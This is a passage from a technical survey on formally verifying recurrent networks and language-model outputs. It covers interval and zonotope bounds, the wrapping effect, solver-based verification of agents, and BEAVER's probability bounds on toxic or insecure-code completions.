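It is unclear whether the tighter softmax bounds would hurt training for a relaxed decoder, because Dathathri trained only with the corner formulas. The bound that uses the sum of the weights and the exact range over the logit box both change continuously with the logit bounds, so neither has the jumps that Jovanović and colleagues warned about, but they could still be more sensitive than the corner formulas.

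Choosing the temperature involves a similar compromise. A colder softmax approximates the argmax more closely but is steeper near a tie, so the best temperature for training is probably not the coldest. The mismatch is acceptable during training because a relaxed bound that is too optimistic leads to a failed proof for the hard decoder rather than a false guarantee.

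## Long outputs and large models

The proofs described so far cover short outputs from small networks. Dathathri's language model had 64 units per layer and generated ten words, and the cleaning robot took ten steps. To go further, some researchers bound the hidden state of a recurrent network over hundreds or thousands of steps. Others fix one prompt and follow its likely continuations token by token, which works for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

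### When intervals stay tight over time

Xie and Alanwar studied networks in which each state coordinate follows the update

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The decay aₜ determines how much of the old state remains, and the injection uₜ adds new information. Both can depend on the tokens around step t, so a verifier first computes an interval for each. Wide intervals for these coefficients make the bounds loose within a step. The bounds can also loosen from one step to the next if carrying the interval forward adds states that no sequence of allowed coefficients can produce. Xie and Alanwar call a method exact in time if it never adds such states.

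Interval bounds stay exact over time when each coordinate has its own nonnegative decay. Mamba, a state-space model that reads text of any length with a fixed-size state, and minGRU, a simplified GRU, both have this form. Suppose the decay aₜ lies in [0.8, 0.9], the input term uₜ lies in [0.1, 0.3], and the state starts at 0. The lower bound follows L ← 0.8L + 0.1 and approaches 0.5, while the upper bound follows U ← 0.9U + 0.3 and approaches 3. The state can reach both bounds, because the coefficients could be 0.8 and 0.1 at every step, or 0.9 and 0.3. The interval is therefore exact after any number of steps, and a verifier can calculate its limit without going through them.

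The coefficient intervals can still be loose because both coefficients in minGRU depend on the same gate, as in Dathathri's GRUs. For example, if the gate lies in [0.1, 0.2] and the proposed new value is exactly 1, the true state never exceeds 1, but its computed interval approaches [0.5, 2].

To measure looseness in trained networks, Xie and Alanwar divided the drop in margin under interval bounds by the drop that the network's gradients predict for a tiny input change. A ratio of 1 would be ideal. They trained two-layer models of width 64 to classify film reviews and placed neutral text before each review. Lengthening this text from 256 to 4,096 words multiplied the ratio by only 0.69 to 1.06, although their theorems don't guarantee this for models with several layers. The ratio was between 508 and 178,000 in networks with ordinary training, and verified training reduced it to about 2.

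### Rotating states

Intervals work badly when the update mixes coordinates. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two coordinates, p and q, which both start at 0:

p ← 0.6p + 0.6q + 0.5x

q ← −0.6p + 0.6q + 0.5x

Each new input x lies between −ε and ε. Apart from the input, every step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its distance from the origin by 15%. The effect of old inputs therefore fades, and the state stays within 4.67ε of the origin.

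The interval rule uses the absolute values of the weights. If p and q both lie within r of 0, their new radius is 0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5ε = 1.2r + 0.5ε. Starting from 0, the radius after t steps is

0.5ε (1 + 1.2 + ... + 1.2ᵗ⁻¹) = 2.5ε (1.2ᵗ − 1)

| Step | Radius of the interval for p | Largest value p can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
| 2 | 1.1ε | 1.1ε |
| 5 | 3.7ε | 1.7ε |
| 10 | 13.0ε | 2.5ε |
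| 20 | 93.3ε | 2.9ε |
| 50 | about 22,700ε | 3.0ε |

The excess comes from the corners of the box. Rotating a square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the upright square around that diamond has corners that no state reaches. The next rotation moves those corners onto the axes, so the next square has to be even larger. This is the wrapping effect, known in interval arithmetic since the 1960s. If a step rotates by an angle θ and scales by s, it multiplies the box's radius by s(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). At 45 degrees, the box grows whenever s is above 0.71, even though the states shrink for any s below 1.

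A disk keeps its shape when it rotates. In this example, its radius follows ρ ← 0.85ρ + 0.71ε and approaches 4.67ε. When the rotation does not depend on the input, a disk's radius is at most π/2 times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state, for any number of steps. Xie and Alanwar also trained state-space models whose states rotate. The looseness ratio with boxes was about 5 × 10⁶⁵ even without added text, while with disks it stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length.

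### Gated cells

LSTMs and GRUs compute their gates from the hidden state, which makes their updates harder to bound. Interval bounds can be much too loose even when the gates are constant. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM with two hidden units whose reachable states all lie within a distance proportional to ε of each other, yet its interval bounds approach a width of at least 0.94 for every ε above 0. More precise inputs (smaller ε) delay this only slightly, because the time until the interval reaches half that width grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

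Their trained GRUs and LSTMs showed the same problem. For each review, they changed one token's embedding and looked for the largest change for which the bounds still proved that the prediction would stay the same. For tokens 16 steps before the end, this radius was at most about 1/8,000 of its value for the last tokens. For tokens 128 or more steps before the end, interval bounds proved nothing. On a typical review, the true effect of a change shrank with each token, but the effect calculated with intervals grew by roughly 17% to 130% per token.

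Zonotopes, which track shared dependencies, reached much further back. With a budget of 2,048 noise variables, they retained at least a tenth of the original radius on most reviews up to 128 tokens back in the GRU and 512 in the LSTM. CROWN's linear bounds did the same at 64 tokens on every review tested, but each took 160 to 181 seconds to compute.

Dathathri also passed intervals through GRUs, and verified training kept the intervals tight enough for captions and ten-word continuations. Verifying outputs of hundreds of tokens would probably require a different recurrence or a kind of bound that takes more compute.

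### Training for contexts of any length

Training against bounds on inputs of a fixed length can reduce the loss without tightening the bounds on much longer inputs. In Mamba and minGRU, the injection shrinks in proportion to 1 − a as the decay a approaches 1. If a coordinate has a = 0.9999 and its injection is uncertain by 0.0001, its state is uncertain by only 0.05 after 512 tokens, but this uncertainty approaches 1 as the input gets longer. A loss computed on 512-token reviews includes only the 0.05. Gradient descent can reduce that loss by making the coordinate decay even more slowly, which does not tighten the bounds on very long inputs.

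In the first training study by Xie and Alanwar, the Mamba and minGRU models lost their proofs for infinitely long contexts, mostly because of slow coordinates. A third type of model, whose injection does not shrink as theirs does, kept its proofs. Accuracy was only 62% to 68%. Xie and Alanwar stopped the study and reported that it had not met their preregistered predictions.

Their second study added the long-run bound to the loss. The new term covers reviews preceded by any number of copies of a stretch of text, from none to infinitely many, where an attacker can replace words with synonyms in each copy. They also capped each coordinate's memory at about 512 tokens. The minGRU model then averaged 83.7% accuracy over three runs. Proofs that held for every number of copies covered 72.2% of the reviews, only 2.8 percentage points less than proofs for the review alone.

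Mamba kept 99.0% of its proofs under this training, but its accuracy fell by 9.9 points on average and ended below 78% in two of the three runs. With a gentler training schedule and neither the new term nor the cap, Mamba kept 78.5% of its proofs for the infinite limit, so the schedule was partly responsible for the first study's failure.

The cap also makes the guarantee less meaningful. By the time a capped model reaches the review, it no longer retains most of the earlier copies, so a proof for endless copies is little stronger than a proof for one. When neutral text followed the review instead, the capped models' outputs had no detectable trace of the review after 4,096 words. On a separate task that required memory, only a cap of 2,048 tokens, twice the span the task required, preserved both the proofs and most of the memory.

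### From reading text to writing it

Xie and Alanwar perturbed the text that a classifier reads and did not verify tokens that a model generates and feeds back to itself. Their exactness result requires the coefficients at each step to vary independently of the state, but in a decoder the state determines the next token, which determines the next coefficients. Intervals remain sound if the verifier feeds in the hull of the candidate tokens' embeddings, but they are no longer exact in time because they combine states with tokens that those states would never produce.

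One of their tests suggests how difficult such proofs would be. They bounded the effect of all contexts, of any length, built from a fixed set of tokens. The problem is similar when many candidates remain at every step of a long output. When the set had only one token, they proved that no context could change the prediction for 85.5% of reviews with Mamba and 75.7% with minGRU. With 8 or 64 tokens, they could not prove this for any review. Long interval proofs will therefore probably depend on settling nearly every token choice.

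### Solvers for agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues verified agents that do feed their choices back. Each agent is a recurrent network that observes a simulated environment, picks an action and carries its hidden state to the next step. Their verifier first computes bounds and, if these are inconclusive, uses the bound-assisted mixed-integer method described earlier.

One agent steers a moon lander through unpredictable wind. It has two recurrent layers of 32 units and chooses among four actions, so its loop resembles a greedy decoder with a vocabulary of four. These are the times, in seconds, needed to determine whether the lander's tilt is always below 6 degrees at a given step:

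| Step | Solver-based method from 2019 | Newer solver encoding alone | Bounds, then solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Bounds alone were enough for this limit at step 3 but proved nothing from step 4 on. At those later steps, they still made the solver 1.3 to 4.1 times as fast across the three tilt limits tested. The combined method took about eight times as long for step 10 as for step 5. If that growth continued, step 50 would take about 180 years.

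Hosseini and colleagues also verified that some conditions hold at every step, however long the agent runs. Their verifier looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set meets the condition, the condition always holds. For an agent with two layers of 16 units that balances a pole on a cart, each proof took less than 12 seconds. An agent with one layer of 32 units was much harder to verify, and two of its four checks reached the limit of 10,000 seconds.

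No algorithm can decide for every recurrent network with unlimited precision whether it ever picks the end token, because such networks can simulate any computer program. For networks built from affine layers and ReLUs, an algorithm can always decide whether the model picks the end token within K steps, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. A verifier can prove that a run never stops if it finds that the same complete state, including the hidden state, occurs twice before the end token. This also works for recurrent networks, where repeated words alone don't prove that the run never stops.

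### Splitting hidden units

A verifier can also tighten the bounds by splitting the interval of a hidden unit, as Lin and Hong (2026) do in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. If the input to a ReLU lies in [−0.04, 0.09], a linear bound has to cover both sides of the bend at 0. They repeat the calculation for [−0.04, 0] and for [0, 0.09], and on each part the ReLU is exactly linear. In their worked example, the split raises the lower bound on the correct class's margin from −0.03 to 0.10 on one part and 0.04 on the other, which completes the proof.

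Each split requires calculating all later steps twice, so it matters which units are split. Lin and Hong estimate how much each unit contributes to the correct logit and keep the five most influential ones whose intervals contain 0. They split the earliest of these first so that later steps start from tighter bounds.

The method was tested by enlarging the allowed input change until linear bounds failed, then trying splitting at that size. The table gives the number of successes for ReLU networks that read small photographs as sequences.

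| Sequence length | 16 hidden units | 32 hidden units | 64 hidden units | 128 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The allowed change rose in steps of 0.001, so a success can mean only a slightly larger certified radius. Splitting is also less effective on longer sequences, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. For pen strokes of 45 steps and networks with 128 units, it succeeded in 6 of 50 cases with ReLU and 1 of 50 with the smooth activation tanh. Splitting also helped small LSTMs, but again mostly on short sequences.

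In a decoder, it is probably better to split on token choices than on hidden units. Branching over the candidate tokens fixes the next embedding in each branch, whereas splitting one hidden unit reduces only one of many sources of error.

### Following the likely continuations of one prompt

For a single prompt, there is no set of inputs to bound. *BEAVER* and Spieker et al.'s method need only a tree of likely outputs in this case.

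Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *end*, and the condition is that the output never contains *b*. The model's probabilities for the first token are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order. An output that starts with *b* violates the condition, so the probability of meeting it is at most 0.7. An output that ends immediately meets it, so the probability is at least 0.1. The other 0.6 is the probability of outputs that start with *a*. If running the model again after *a* gives 0.2 for *a*, 0.1 for *b* and 0.7 for *end*, the lower bound rises by 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.42 and the upper bound falls by 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.06. The probability of meeting the condition is then between 0.52 and 0.64. The remaining gap of 0.12 is the probability of outputs that start with *a*, *a*.

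This calculation needs no relaxation because every branch consists of real tokens. The verifier feeds their exact embeddings into the real model and reads off the probabilities. It can keep several tokens along with their probabilities, so it doesn't have to determine which one has the highest probability. It also doesn't need gradients or bounds on the layers inside the network. Each extension of the tree takes one ordinary run of the model, so the method can handle very large models.

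*BEAVER* always extends the most probable unfinished output. The paper proves that, among verifiers that extend one unfinished output per run, no other order reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs.

The experiments used five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 adversarial prompts per task. In one task, the models completed C or C++ code at a point where the original line was insecure. In another, they continued provocative text, and a classifier judged whether the result was toxic. Outputs had at most 32 tokens. A prompt counts as risky if the bounds prove that the probability of a violation is above 10%, and as safe if they prove that it is not.

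| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Verification took about two minutes per prompt. The comparison method samples complete outputs and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also valid, but it wastes runs on repeated outputs. On toxic text, *BEAVER* found 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the runs. On code, it found only 1.2 times as many, and 40% to 54% of the prompts remained undecided even though the outputs were short.

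The guarantees apply to sampling at temperature 1, not to greedy decoding. Outputs that reach the 32-token cap count as complete, so these experiments do not test whether the model stops by itself.

Reasoning models write far more than 32 tokens, so the *BEAVER* paper samples a chain of reasoning and verifies only the answer that follows it. It tests two models on ten code prompts, with 50 chains for each. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

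### Covering many prompts

Spieker and colleagues turn the tree for each prompt into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. They analyse the chain with the model checker PRISM. The total probability of the explored outputs that satisfy a property is a lower bound on the probability of that property.

Their manufacturing planner is a four-layer transformer with 53 tokens. Its input describes a part by six features, which allows only 7,840 different parts, so they could build a separate tree for every part in the test set. They then counted the parts for which the model was at least 90% likely to put the operations in an acceptable order, such as shaping a part before finishing its surface. The share was 25.2% after training on 10% of the parts, 97.1% after training on 30% and 100% after training on 50%. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal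 this difference, since it was at least 99.7% in all three cases.

These results concern acceptable outputs, for which a lower bound is conservative. Proving that bad outputs never occur is harder. With at least 10% of the parts in training, no explored path had its operations in the wrong order, but a dropped path could still have them in the wrong order.

The trees for the 87-million-parameter molecule generator averaged 13,150 states, compared with about 16 for a well-trained planner. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the explored outputs included no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, complete outputs accounted for 24.8% of the probability on average and valid molecules for 8.4%. The bounds are probably wide because complete outputs accounted for so little of the probability.

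Bounds for one prompt don't apply to another, because changing a single word can change every probability in the tree and neither method bounds the change. Checking every input is feasible for 7,840 parts, and greedy decoding would need only one complete output for each, but most sets of prompts are too large to check this way.

A random sample can support a weaker claim. The *BEAVER* paper treats its 300 prompts per task as a sample from a much larger collection of requests combined with jailbreak instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 83% of the prompts in the toxicity collection are risky for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama, and at least 14% are risky for Qwen3-4B. But a sample could easily miss a rare prompt that causes a violation, which a proof for the whole set would have to cover.

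### Greedy transformers over sets of prompts

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have proved a property of a large transformer's greedy output for a whole set of prompts, though the nearest results cover parts of the problem.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* verifies a single decoding step of a realistically sized model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Verifying the next token over a small neighbourhood of an input takes about 18 seconds on one processor core.

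*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) analyzes outputs of several tokens. It bounds how much the model's output can vary among prompts that differ by a permutation. If the largest deviation is less than half of what the paper calls the peak-to-peak difference, the output is provably the same for all of these prompts. This resembles the earlier rule that a token with margin m keeps the highest logit if every logit moves by less than m/2.

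Certifying each token separately would not be enough, because a certificate for one token assumes that all the tokens before it stay the same. If an attacker can change an earlier token, the certificate gives no guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) makes this point in the related setting of tampered training data.

For a set S of prompts, a verifier can prove all the output tokens together. Suppose the hard decoder produces y₁, ..., y_K for one prompt in S. The verifier appends these tokens to every prompt in S and bounds the margin of each yₜ at its position, in a single pass. If all the margins are positive, every prompt produces y₁ first. The second step then receives y₁, as assumed, so every prompt produces y₂ next, and so on. Every prompt in S therefore has the same output, of known length.

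In a transformer, such a pass avoids the build-up of uncertainty over time that affects recurrent networks. If the generated tokens are fixed, uncertainty about the prompt can reach a later logit only through the layers, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the output. Depth is the difficulty, because interval bounds loosen rapidly from layer to layer in ordinarily trained networks, as tests by Shi and colleagues showed.

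This approach also works only when every prompt in S should produce the same text. A length limit allows different prompts to produce different outputs, so proving it for a varied set of prompts would require the verifier to follow several candidates at many steps.
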